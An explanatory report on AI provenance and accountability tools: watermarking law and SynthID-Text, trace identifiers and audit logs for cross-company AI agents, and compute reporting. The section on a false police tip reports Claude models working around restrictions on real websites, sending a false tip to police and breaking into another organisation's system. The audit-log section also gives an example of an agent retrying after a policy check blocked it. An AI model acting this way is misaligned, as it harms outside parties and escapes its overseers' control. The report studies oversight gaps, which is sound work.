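A platform could comply with the ban by keeping the original manifest in a picture it resizes, but the hashes would no longer match. A checker would then warn users of tampering, even though the picture had only been resized. The statute does not explicitly require platforms to sign a new manifest for the resized copy, although the duty to provide a reliable indication gives them some reason to do so.

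Platforms also have no duty to act on data that doesn't follow a widely adopted standard, or to look for AI content that arrives without such data. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so one violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million. That is very little for the owner of Instagram or YouTube, though a court might find several violations on the same day. Only the attorney general and local government lawyers can sue for the penalty.

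The hidden disclosure required of generators must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible. A manifest can't offer that permanence, because anyone can remove it by taking a screenshot. A company that relies on C2PA metadata alone will struggle to meet the standard if it could also have put a watermark in the picture itself.

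## Watermarks in AI output

A watermark is part of the picture, sound or text, so it survives when a platform deletes the file's metadata. In Ali's test, OpenAI's detector found watermarks in pictures whose metadata X had removed. The editing program and the platform do not need to cooperate, but the generator still has to apply the watermark, and someone with a matching detector has to look for it. If each of these two takes part 90% of the time, coverage is 81%, compared with 59% for a chain of five.

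Text is harder to watermark than pictures, audio or video because, as *From Forensics to Ecosystems* explains, it contains far less detail in which to hide a pattern. OpenAI uses SynthID, Google DeepMind's family of watermarks, for images and, since July 2026, for audio. Anyone can check both with OpenAI's public tool. None of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic offers the public a detector for text.

### How SynthID-Text marks a sentence

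A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. It calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A watermark uses a secret key, instead of the usual random number, to settle the choice.

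Google DeepMind published its method, SynthID-Text, in 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of it. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the steps. The model first draws several candidate tokens from its usual probabilities. The software combines the key with the preceding tokens to give each candidate a score, which looks random to anyone without the key. The candidates then enter a knockout tournament, where the higher score wins each match, and the model outputs the winning token. Adding rounds gives the key more influence over which token wins.

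To check a text, the detector uses the same key to recalculate every token's score and takes the average. A person writing without the key picks high-scoring and low-scoring tokens about equally often. Watermarked text has a higher average because high-scoring tokens won the tournaments.

A simplified version shows that the watermark is easier to detect when the model has more real choices between words. Suppose each score is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each tournament is a single match between two candidates. Unmarked text then averages 0.5. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, half of the draws contain both words, and the winner scores 1 three times out of four. In the other half, both candidates are the same word, so the key has no effect and the average stays at 0.5. Marked text therefore averages 0.625 across these choices. With 200 such choices, a detector that wrongly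 flags 1% of unmarked texts would catch about 89% of marked ones. With 50, it would catch about a quarter.

If the model is 99% sure of each word, the average rises only to 0.505. Even with 200 tokens, the detector then catches about 1.4% of marked texts, barely above its false positive rate. Factual answers and code are often nearly this predictable. Only one word correctly completes the title of Newton's *Principia*, and a different token might break a program. Code comments allow more choice of words, so they can carry more of the watermark.

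In the mildest setting of SynthID-Text, the key replaces only the source of randomness, so any single answer is as likely as it would be without the watermark. A stronger setting changes the probabilities to make the watermark easier to detect. Even in the mildest setting, answers to a repeated prompt become more alike if the key never changes.

### What Article 50 requires, and from when

Google began marking text from Gemini's consumer products in 2024, before EU law required it. OpenAI had also built a text watermark but decided not to release it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, OpenAI worried in 2024 that even a low error rate would produce many false accusations, and that detection would most burden people who rely on AI to write in a second language.

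Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI in the EU to mark its output in a machine-readable way and ensure that it is detectable as AI-made. According to the passage quoted in Verfassungsblog (2026), their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as is technically feasible.

Systems already on the EU market had until 2 December to comply. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, attributes the extension to the Digital Omnibus regulation and notes that the extension covered most of the chatbots and image generators people used that summer. Ahmed, in *Complete Guide to EU AI Act Watermarking Requirements for Generative AI*, says the regulation was signed on 8 July, less than a month before the original deadline. An unmarked answer from an older chatbot in October was therefore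 not necessarily a breach.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply. The European Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, but this figure overstates the commitment to watermarks because only Section 1 of the Code covers marking and detection. Section 2 concerns businesses that publish AI content. By September, Section 1 had 95 signatories, including Lufthansa and several sellers of detection tools. Nemecek and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that all 190 promised to provide detectors.

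Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral signed Section 1. xAI, Midjourney and DeepSeek were not on the September list, but Article 50 applies to any company that offers a generator in the EU, whether or not it signs.

| Company | Start of text marking | Where it applies | Who can check a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2024 | Gemini's consumer products | No public check for pasted text |
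| Anthropic | August 2026, for new models | Worldwide | Approved organisations |
| OpenAI | Rollout announced October 2026 | Mainly ChatGPT and Codex in the EU | Approved researchers and organisations first |

The three companies have different gaps in their watermark coverage. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that the watermark also covers Claude models that customers reach through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The model adds the mark as it writes, so a cloud reseller does not have to do anything. Anthropic has since added marking to many older models, though six of them may not mark text reliably under some settings. The company applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit marking to one region.

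OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes a phased rollout. ChatGPT users outside the EU may still get unmarked text, and a post written in Texas can easily reach readers in Paris. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can choose whether to turn the watermark on, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Any of these businesses could therefore leave its output unmarked, although Article 50 may require some of them to mark it.

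### Tests on two open models

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text, in its mild setting, on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, because nobody outside Google or Anthropic can switch off the watermark in Gemini or Claude to measure its effect. They gave each model 500 open-ended questions and generated three answers to each: one with the watermark and two without it, from different random starting points. Comparing the two unwatermarked answers showed how much ordinary answers differ by chance.

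The watermark had no measurable effect on prose quality. Marked and unmarked text were about equally predictable to a separate model, with a difference of 0.3%. An AI judge that compared pairs of answers rated most pairs as ties and showed almost no preference overall.

The team tested code generation on 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each. Gemma's programs passed their tests 61.8% of the time with the watermark and 61.4% without it. Llama's pass rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7% with the watermark, a small drop that is hard to attribute to chance.

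Detection was much weaker than the quality results might suggest. With the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts, it caught 39% of marked prose passages of 200 tokens and 56% to 59% of those of 400 tokens. On code, it did little better than guessing. Given one marked and one unmarked program, it would score the marked one higher only about 55% to 57% of the time. Between a quarter and a third of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

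These results probably understate what a company can achieve. The models were small, and the detector simply averaged the scores, although Google's public software also includes a trained detector. OpenAI uses a different method, textGrain, and reports that it detects about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%. Detection falls to 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. Begeek's *OpenAI va filigraner les textes générés par ChatGPT en Europe* (2026) adds that OpenAI acknowledges weak results on short texts and mathematics.

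According to United Nations University, the Code of Practice partly addresses this limit by excluding texts under 200 tokens. But computer code falls under the same legal duty as prose, even though the method that at least two large providers use barely works on code.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic's August announcement of its watermark angered many Claude users. Some thought the watermark would damage their code or secretly identify them, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic replied that the watermark had no practical effect on quality and carried no identifying information. Nemecek and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot verify the complaints or most of Anthropic's assurances, and they consider this a bigger failure than any weakness in the watermark.

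Tests of the public software cannot show which settings Anthropic uses. A company might sensibly switch the watermark off where the model has little choice of words, as in much code. If it does not disclose the threshold for switching it off, nobody outside the company can tell how much of its output carries a usable watermark, or whether it is meeting its legal duty.

Privacy is even harder to check. The published method stores nothing about the user, but a company could assign each customer a different key and identify the customer by finding which key matches the text. Marked text would look the same to outsiders either way, so only an audit of the keys could show whether a company does this. Outsiders have been able to test one promise, that Anthropic adds no hidden characters or extra tokens, and their tests supported it.

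Companies have published little about watermarking errors. Google compared nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no difference in user ratings between watermarked and unwatermarked text, but it ran the test itself and released only totals. In *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, Stan (2026) found in mid-August that Anthropic had given no rates for false alarms or missed watermarked text. Anthropic's help page now lists many reasons why detection can fail, but still gives no rates.

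Stan also objects that the watermark flags text Claude has only proofread, even though the Act exempts such text. Anthropic says a few corrections may leave too little signal to detect. Without error rates for lightly edited text, a writer cannot know whether Stan or Anthropic is right.

Nemecek and colleagues want companies to release matched answers with and without the watermark, disclose their settings, and provide detectors that give a score instead of only a verdict. They also call for accredited auditors and a standard test. A company could do the first three cheaply on its own, but auditors and a standard test need outside institutions.

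There are good reasons to limit access to the detectors themselves. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* warns that wide access can help people learn to avoid detection, and that anyone who obtains the key can forge the watermark. Researchers have designed watermarks that the public can check but not forge, though it is unclear whether these are practical. These reasons do not justify withholding error rates, which reveal nothing about the key.

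### Generators outside the system

The software that picks each token adds the mark, so someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can choose whether to include it. Article 50 applies to providers, but when a person writes posts at home with a downloaded model, there is no company in between to mark the text. A detector would treat the unmarked posts like human writing.

Other generators are beyond the EU's practical reach because their operators have no business in the EU. CEPA, a think tank, points out that the United States has no federal watermarking requirement and that California's law does not cover text. China requires labels on AI content, so a Chinese company that stays out of the EU's Code may still mark its output at home, but the mark does not help a European reader who has no tool to recognise it.

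*From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that a few companies produce so much AI content that watermarking would cover a large share of it if they agreed to take part. This is plausible for everyday writing but much less so for deliberate deception.

### Many keys and no shared detector

Even if every company marked its text, a reader would need to know which company's detector to use. Anthropic's detector can show only whether Claude was probably involved, since other companies have different keys and may use different methods. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that each run the same open model and mark its output with their own key. Someone who found a suspicious post would have to check it with a hundred detectors.

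Checking a text with all hundred detectors would also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts, and their errors are independent, an unmarked text has a 63% chance of being flagged by at least one of them. To bring that chance down to 1%, each detector's false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000, and it would then miss more marked text.

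In a May study of text marking, the European Commission (2026) named interoperability as a criterion and defined it as whether one detection approach can feasibly work across providers and technologies. No such system exists. Nemecek and colleagues propose a common way to submit a text to every company's detector and receive a score with stated error rates. Companies could then keep their keys secret. False alarms would still accumulate, the problem Hof describes, unless the system also adjusted the thresholds.

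Even detectors that cover only one company's output are hard to find. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from thirteen companies, mostly makers of image, video and audio tools. They found six, and only one recognised every image from its own company's generator. Indicator thought the other seven companies seemed to be breaking the law. California's rules had taken effect, though the EU's extension still covered systems already on the market.

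Access to text detectors is even narrower. Anthropic limits its detector to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and schools, plus some business customers. Google's public Gemini check accepts images, video and audio but not pasted text, according to the editing service Vappingo. Scott Aaronson, who used to work at OpenAI, proposed this family of watermarks in 2022. He welcomed the EU law but was disappointed that the public still had no effective detectors, Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule*.

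### Measuring populations instead of single texts

*From Forensics to Ecosystems*, by Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, suggests that watermarks too weak to judge one text reliably could still help estimate AI use across many texts. Public health researchers similarly test wastewater to track a disease through a city without diagnosing each resident. A university could estimate how much of its students' writing carries an AI watermark, then change its assignments instead of accusing individuals.

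Suppose a detector catches 90% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. If m is the share of texts that carry the mark, the share it flags is

f = 0.9m + 0.01(1 − m)

and therefore

m = (f − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01).

If the detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 essays, f is 0.10 and m is 0.09/0.89, or about 10.1%. Around 90 of the flagged essays have no mark, so a university that punished every flagged student would falsely accuse dozens of them. The estimate of the total corrects for these errors. With 10,000 randomly chosen essays, its margin of sampling error is less than one percentage point.

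But 10.1% is the share of essays with a mark, not the share that AI wrote. To estimate how many AI wrote, the university has to guess what share of AI writing carries a mark, and the estimate changes greatly with that guess. If the university guesses 60%, it would estimate that AI wrote about 17% of the essays (10.1% divided by 0.6).

| Share of AI text assumed to carry a mark | Estimated share of essays that are AI-made |
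|---|---|
| 30% | 34% |
| 45% | 22% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 75% | 13% |
| 90% | 11% |

Collecting more essays would not show which row is right, because the detector cannot distinguish unmarked AI writing from human writing. The university would need other evidence, such as an anonymous survey of which tools students use. Without it, the university can conclude only that at least about 10% of the essays involved AI.

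Trends can mislead in the same way. Suppose AI writes 17% of essays every year, but the watermarked share of AI text rises from 40% to 60% as more companies adopt watermarks. The share of essays the detector flags would rise from 7% to 10%, and a careless reader would conclude that students were using AI much more. This mistake is especially likely now, while companies are still introducing watermarks.

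The 90% detection rate is also an assumption. If the true rate were 39%, as in the test on 200-token passages, the same 1,000 flags would imply that 24% of the essays carried a mark. With the 60% guess, that would mean AI wrote 39% of all the essays. A company can measure detection on fresh output from its own model, but students edit what they hand in, and OpenAI's figures show that editing can sharply reduce detection.

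Counting how many texts carry a watermark, without identifying which ones, removes some of the motive to avoid watermarks, because a student has little to gain from hiding a mark that cannot lead to punishment. It could also ease the dispute over access to detectors. A company could run its detector on a large sample and report only the number of texts flagged, which would reveal much less than verdicts on individual texts.

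A sample used to estimate how much of a platform's content is AI-made has to represent everything on the platform, including material that outsiders rarely see. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* gives the example of a music service that might want to know how much AI-made music it carries but fear that the answer would hurt its reputation. Although a watermark can reach a listener without the service's help, an estimate for the whole catalogue requires the service to supply the recordings, so a service that refuses becomes a holdout again.

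## Action logs of AI agents that work across organisations

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans a step, carries it out with software tools, examines the result and repeats. Agents increasingly pass work to agents and tools that other companies run. When an agent orders goods or fills in a form, each company whose software took part may log its own step. Actions carry no embedded mark like the watermark in a picture or text, so anyone who wants the full record has to join the logs afterwards. The logs can stay with the companies that made them, but each company has to pass on a reference number with the task. If one company drops the number, the logs from before and after that point can't be matched.

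### One order for pumps

Suppose a maintenance manager at a factory asks the factory's agent to buy two replacement pumps at $400 each. The agent hands the job to a purchasing firm's sub-agent. The sub-agent picks a supplier and calls an ordering tool from a separate software company, and the tool fills in the form on the supplier's website. The supplier receives an order for 200 pumps, worth $80,000.

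| Party | What its records contain | What they often lack |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | The request and any approval | The companies that handled the job |
| Factory's agent | Instructions, plan and handoff | What happened after the handoff |
| Purchasing firm's sub-agent | The job as received, searches and tool calls | Who asked for the pumps and who approved them |
| Ordering tool | The purchasing firm's access key, the form's contents, the time | The original request |
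| Supplier's website | The order, a network address, the time | Whether software placed the order, and for whom |

If a factory's agent passes a job to a sub-agent and a quantity of two becomes 200 along the way, a trace identifier helps an investigator find where it changed. The factory's agent creates the identifier, a random number, for the task, records it beside every step in its log and sends it with the job. If the sub-agent and any tool or website involved also record the number and pass it on, a search for it brings up every step. Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, specifies where the number goes in a web request. A second number identifies the step that sent the request, so the investigator can also put the steps in order.

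Suppose the purchasing firm ignores the factory's job number and files the job under one of its own. Its logs may be excellent, but nothing connects them to the factory's. The factory can show that it asked for two pumps and the supplier can show that it received an order for 200, but neither can find the step where the quantity changed. An investigator could try to match the records by time, but if the purchasing firm starts ten jobs a second, and delays and inaccurate clocks leave a margin of 30 seconds, 300 jobs would fit. The product and delivery address would narrow these down if the firm logged them and is willing to look.

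The purchasing firm may have a good reason to drop the number. Trace Context lets a company replace incoming identifiers with new ones as they enter its network, which protects its systems from abuse by outsiders.

Other information can disappear along with the number. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how context shrinks at each handoff. The factory's agent might send only a summary of the request, and the sub-agent might then call the tool with a credential that identifies the purchasing firm's software but not the manager. The tool company would not know what the manager wanted.

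The job goes through three handoffs between the factory and the website. Even if each one independently preserves the identifier 90% of the time, all three preserve it in only 73% of tasks.

An identifier proves nothing by itself, because anyone can copy or invent one. If the companies dispute who is to blame for the 200 pumps, each has a reason to edit its log. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks the possible safeguards. The weakest logs have none. Better ones are append-only, or link their entries with hashes so that changing one entry breaks the links after it. The strongest carry digital signatures that outsiders can verify. Only two of the approaches surveyed offered any protection against undetected tampering. A company cannot fix an unprotected log after a dispute begins, because a new signature does not show that the log was accurate before the company signed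 it.

### Rules that a log cannot settle

Joining the logs helps only if they contain the details an auditor needs. Suppose the factory requires a manager's approval for any order above $10,000. Its agent logs the time, tool and amount of every order, but the log has no field for approvals. An auditor can find every order above the limit but can't tell whether anyone approved it, and more entries of the same kind would not help.

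Nian and colleagues state this as a general result about rules that software can check mechanically, such as a requirement for approval before an agent uses a certain tool. When an auditor checks a rule π against a log L, the answer can be "comply", "violate" or "undecidable", which they write as ⊥. Let F be the set of fields that the rule needs. If some field f in F is missing from every relevant entry, then

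π(L) = ⊥.

The proof takes one step. Deciding the rule requires every field in F to appear somewhere in the relevant entries, and f appears in none of them. The team concedes that the result is not deep, but it matters a great deal in practice because whoever designs the log's format also determines, perhaps without realising it, which rules an auditor can check.

If the factory's log has an approval field that reliably records every approval, a blank field means that nobody approved the $80,000 order, and the auditor can call it a violation. If the log has no such field, approved and unapproved orders leave identical entries. The auditor might settle the matter with other evidence, such as the manager's email, but would need a way to match the email to the order.

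A log can also omit events that an auditor needs to interpret an action. In one example in *Auditable Agents*, an agent reads customer records and sends an email, and the log includes both actions. It omits that a policy check blocked an earlier email, that the agent tried again with different wording, and that a person approved the second attempt. The auditor therefore cannot tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or got around a rule.

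The number of logged events is a poor measure of a log's quality. Nian and colleagues separately measure what share of relevant actions appear in a log and how much of the necessary detail each entry preserves. A log that lists all 1,000 of an agent's tool calls but keeps only one of the five details needed to reconstruct each call scores 100% on the first measure and 20% on the second.

Within one system, keeping better records adds little delay. A program called Aegis, which checks and logs each tool call before it runs, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds across 1,000 calls, while a language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. Its signed records included each call's arguments, output and policy decision. But Aegis reliably identified only the software that made the call, not the full chain of people and agents behind it. The same team built and tested Aegis, so independent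 tests would be stronger evidence.

Some rules would be hard to check even with perfect records. For example, it takes judgement to decide whether an agent disclosed "information that could identify the customer". The proof does not cover rules of this kind.

### A lender whose logs did not match its cases

Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe a similar failure in a working system. An unnamed American institution used AI agents to check the identities of people applying for a consumer credit product. An orchestrating agent passed tasks to sub-agents that verified documents, fetched credit bureau data and looked up the institution's policies. About four in five cases finished the same day, while a typical case had previously taken two or three days.

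US law gave the lender a strong reason to keep good records. A lender that turns an applicant down must state its main reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors it considered. The lender therefore has to know which documents and checks led to that decision.

The agents' tool calls produced logs that were good enough for debugging, but the entries were not linked to the case number that the lender used for each applicant. An auditor who started from a rejected applicant's case could not reliably find the policy checks and document retrievals behind the rejection. According to Guda and colleagues, the problem was found through internal audit rather than security testing.

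To fix the problem, the team used the case number as a trace identifier. Every tool call had to carry the number, and the system logged every response under it. Internal auditors could then reconstruct all the tool calls in a case from the case number alone. But the existing tools had no place for the number, so the team had to change, retest and revalidate every one of them. The team concluded that developers need to plan for audits when they design a tool's interface, because adding logs around the tool later cannot solve the problem.

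The lender's tools used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public repositories for this protocol, created between November 2024 and February 2026. The lender could require changes to its own tools, but nobody has the authority to require them across the wider market.

Guda and colleagues also propose a stricter design that fails closed. Before a decision takes effect, software checks that the case has a complete trail of evidence and sends any incomplete case to a person. They prove that this check passes exactly the cases that meet all their conditions, which include using only permitted tools and current policies. The proof assumes that every tool call goes through the component that logs it. Logged events have consecutive numbers, so a missing entry normally leaves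 a gap. But if even one script calls a tool directly, the call gets no number and leaves no gap. Nobody can detect this holdout from the log, and the check may approve a case that broke the rules. The team considers this the main way the design would fail in practice.

The account comes from people who worked on the deployment, and the institution's records are confidential, so outsiders cannot confirm it. It also describes a fairly easy case, because one institution controlled the whole process and had a legal reason to repair it.

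### Tracing inside companies and between them

Many organisations cannot reliably trace agents' actions even across their own environments. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025 (*The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents*, 2026). Of these, 28% said their organisation could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system in all its environments, 46% said it could do so only in some, 9% said it could not do so at all, and 16% were unsure. Some 45% had tools for tracing a session from end to end, so having the tools was evidently not always enough to make actions traceable in every environment.

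The 28% figure may overstate how many companies could find a responsible person. A company that can trace the pump order only to a shared software account could fairly say it traced the order to a "system", although many people might use that account. The figure could also be too low, because Strata Identity, which paid for the survey and helped write the questions, sells identity software and benefits if companies appear to have a problem. The answers are also self-reported and more than a year old. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations in another survey could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. Another vendor, Aembit, commissioned that survey.

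These surveys mostly concern what companies know about their own agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), funded by the Australian government and published in August, considers what happens when agents from different companies interact. It separates the question of which agent caused an outcome from the question of which person or organisation authorised that agent. Inside one company, existing technology is largely enough to answer both. When several companies are involved, even if each logs its own agents diligently, investigators cannot join the logs unless the companies have agreed on shared identities and compatible records. The researchers call this a broken attribution chain. Their paper offers a framework for analysing such failures but does not measure how often they occur.

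Contracts can fill some of the gaps in these logs. The factory can require the purchasing firm to preserve trace identifiers, and the firm can require the same of the company that makes the ordering tool. A marketplace can make preserving them a condition of entry. Contracts help much less on the open web, where a supplier may receive an order from an agent whose operator it has never dealt with and must decide immediately how to treat the request. Even a complete record may not identify a culprit, because some harm results from many agents each doing something reasonable.

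### Signed requests to websites

A website's operator normally has little information about who is visiting. Each request comes from a network address and includes a line of text with the name of the visitor's software, but the software can put any name there. An agent that works through a person's own browser may look just like that person.

Web Bot Auth authenticates an agent's requests much as DKIM authenticates email. The agent's software signs each request, and the operator publishes the public key at a known web address, where the website or a company that filters its traffic can fetch the key. The signature covers the website's name and the signature's creation and expiry times, so an eavesdropper cannot reuse it on another site or after it expires.

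A valid signature proves that whoever holds the operator's key signed a request to that website at about that time. It does not show who gave the agent its task, whether that person allowed this action, or whether the agent is honest. If the company behind the ordering tool signs the request for 200 pumps, the supplier learns that company's name but nothing about the purchasing firm or the factory. To identify the manager, an investigator would still need the trace identifier and the other companies' logs.

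Some large companies adopted the method early. Cloudflare, which helped develop Web Bot Auth, listed OpenAI's ChatGPT agent among the first signed agents in August 2025. Amazon added signing to its cloud browser for agents that autumn, and Akamai, a content delivery network like Cloudflare, also began to recognise signatures. Operators have an incentive to sign because websites may let a recognised agent skip the puzzles they use to block bots.

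Signing is voluntary, and Reid and colleagues point out that signed identities cover only the agents whose operators choose to use them. A website cannot simply refuse unsigned requests, because people using ordinary browsers do not sign theirs. An operator that wants to hide its agent can therefore leave out the signature and use the pages meant for people. Puzzles meant to tell humans from software are of limited help, since capable agents increasingly solve them.

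*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, documents the design, capabilities and safety features of 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with developers. Twenty-one of the agents did not disclose by default that they were AI, and only seven had published stable identifiers that websites could use to recognise them. Most developers also published little about safety testing.

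The Index counts products, not visits, so a few popular agents that identify themselves could account for much of the traffic. It also relies largely on what developers disclose, and some will have changed their practices since. Even so, a website that recognised all seven published identifiers would have had no comparable way to recognise the other 23 agents.

Recognising an agent is easier than finding its owner. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners for more than 1.5 million registered agents. One person can run thousands of agents, so a website that treats each agent as a separate customer or reviewer is easy to manipulate.

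### A false tip to the police

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions its Claude models took on real websites during tests and internal work, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic found the tip about two months later. Fortune reported that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

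The police and Anthropic each had only part of the evidence. The police had the tip, but it was marked as spam, and a false tip from an AI model can look much like one from a prankster. Anthropic could have established that Claude sent it, but did not notice for two months. If the testing software had signed its requests and the police website had checked the signatures, the police could have known in July which company to contact. Even then, someone would have had to follow up on a message that looked like spam.

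Anthropic overlooked an incident in its own records for even longer, about seven months. SecurityWeek reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests that it believed had involved internet access, and found three incidents. The scan missed a separate batch, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that was investigating the incidents. That batch contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system.

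Anthropic described the impact of the actions in its October report as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI said the same month that it had extended its internal monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs of its strongest models. Closer monitoring should help AI companies find incidents sooner, but the owners of affected websites still depend on those companies to recognise what happened and tell them.

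### Privacy and small developers

More detailed logs are more useful to investigators but may reveal more about the people in them. A complete record of an agent's work could include a customer's messages, bank details and medical questions. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that such records can conflict with laws requiring companies to collect as little personal data as possible. They suggest redaction, restricted access and storing hashes instead of the data, but have not established which of these methods would leave enough detail for an audit. For example, an auditor could use a hash of the pump order to confirm that a copy is genuine, but could not tell from the hash alone whether the order was for two pumps or 200.

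Trace identifiers need not threaten privacy. A random number that an agent uses for only one task reveals nothing about the user, but if the agent used the same number for months, websites could combine their records to track that user. The companies in the chain also do not need to see one another's full logs. Each could keep its own and release the relevant entries only for an investigation.

Deleting logs early protects privacy but can destroy evidence. Guda and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to keep logs for at least six months. That would have been long enough to find the false police tip, but might not have been for the January break-in, which Anthropic found about seven months later.

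How much a signed request reveals about a user depends on who runs the agent. A signature from OpenAI identifies the company but not which of its many users made the request. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer may be its only user, so a stable signing key would identify that person on every site the agent visits. This is a good reason to require less identification from an agent that only reads public pages than from one that submits orders or police tips.

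Small developers may also be shut out. Creating a key is easy, but website operators still have to decide which keys to trust, and they are more likely to recognise OpenAI's than a newcomer's. If the companies that filter web traffic blocked unfamiliar agents, a small developer could sign every request correctly and still lose access to much of the web. Strict rules may even reduce oversight. Surapani and colleagues warn that burdensome registration inside companies leads staff to run agents in secret, and recommend making the approved route the easier one.

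A free and widely trusted service that issued identities to agents would help small developers. Let's Encrypt did this for websites by issuing free certificates automatically. Reid and colleagues find no equivalent for agents, and no single organisation with both the authority and the funding to create one.

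## Reporting of computing power used to train AI

Training a leading AI model can use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Several laws use the number of calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), to decide which developers have extra duties. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) explains that computing power appeals to regulators because large training runs need power and equipment that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict access to the best chips, and operations can be counted. But the count comes from the developer, and Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check it.

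A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would take about seven million hours to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 such chips would take 29 days. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would require 100,000 chips.

### What each company can see

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three equal stages. It runs the first on its own machines, the second on machines rented from a cloud provider, and the third on capacity from a reseller, which buys in bulk from another cloud provider. The whole run exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but each stage uses only 4 × 10²⁵.

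| Party | What it can see | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Chips sold and their first buyers | Where the chips went later and what they run |
| Data centre operator | Number of chips, power use, network traffic | Who is behind a tenant's account |
| Cloud provider | Account holder, chip-hours, how the chips are connected | The customer's use of other providers or its own machines |
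| Reseller | Its own customer and that customer's bookings | Computing the customer gets elsewhere |
| Developer | The whole run | Nothing, but it may gain from understating the total |

Cloud providers already keep detailed usage records for billing, so Ansari rates this source as usable today. Its main weakness is that each provider's records cover only its own systems. Providers could compare records, but they compete with one another and have to protect their customers' privacy.

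Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that would reveal less. Each provider would total every customer's chip-hours, without looking at code or data, and issue a warning when the total reached a set fraction of the threshold. If the warning came at a quarter of 10²⁶, both providers in the example would issue one. A regulator who received both could start adding up the total if the second warning named the developer, but it would name the reseller.

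### Thresholds in American and European law

US Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. As Rahman (2026) explains in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers also had to disclose how they managed cybersecurity and other risks. Separate reporting requirements covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

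The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and sets penalties of up to $1 million. Both laws use these thresholds to decide which developers have further obligations, such as publishing safety information or reporting serious incidents. Neither law requires cloud providers to report their customers' training runs, so regulators have no other figures to compare with the developer's.

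Even an accurate count of the computing used in training can understate a model's abilities. Ansari points out that fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. A developer can also train a large model, keep it private and use its output to train a smaller one for sale. The smaller model may fall below the threshold although much of its ability came from the larger one. Other models perform better when they use more computing to answer a question, which a training threshold does not count.

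### Resellers in the 2024 cloud proposal

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed bringing cloud companies into the reporting chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. They would also have to report transactions that could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model with the potential to aid cyberattacks. The department would set the technical conditions for such models, which might include a computing threshold.

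American resellers would have the same duties as providers. For foreign resellers, the department planned to work through the American companies that supply them. If a foreign developer rented chips from a reseller in its own country, the reseller would have to check the developer's identity, recognise that the job was a large training run and report it to the American provider. The provider would pass the report to the department, and would have to cut off any foreign reseller that did not report.

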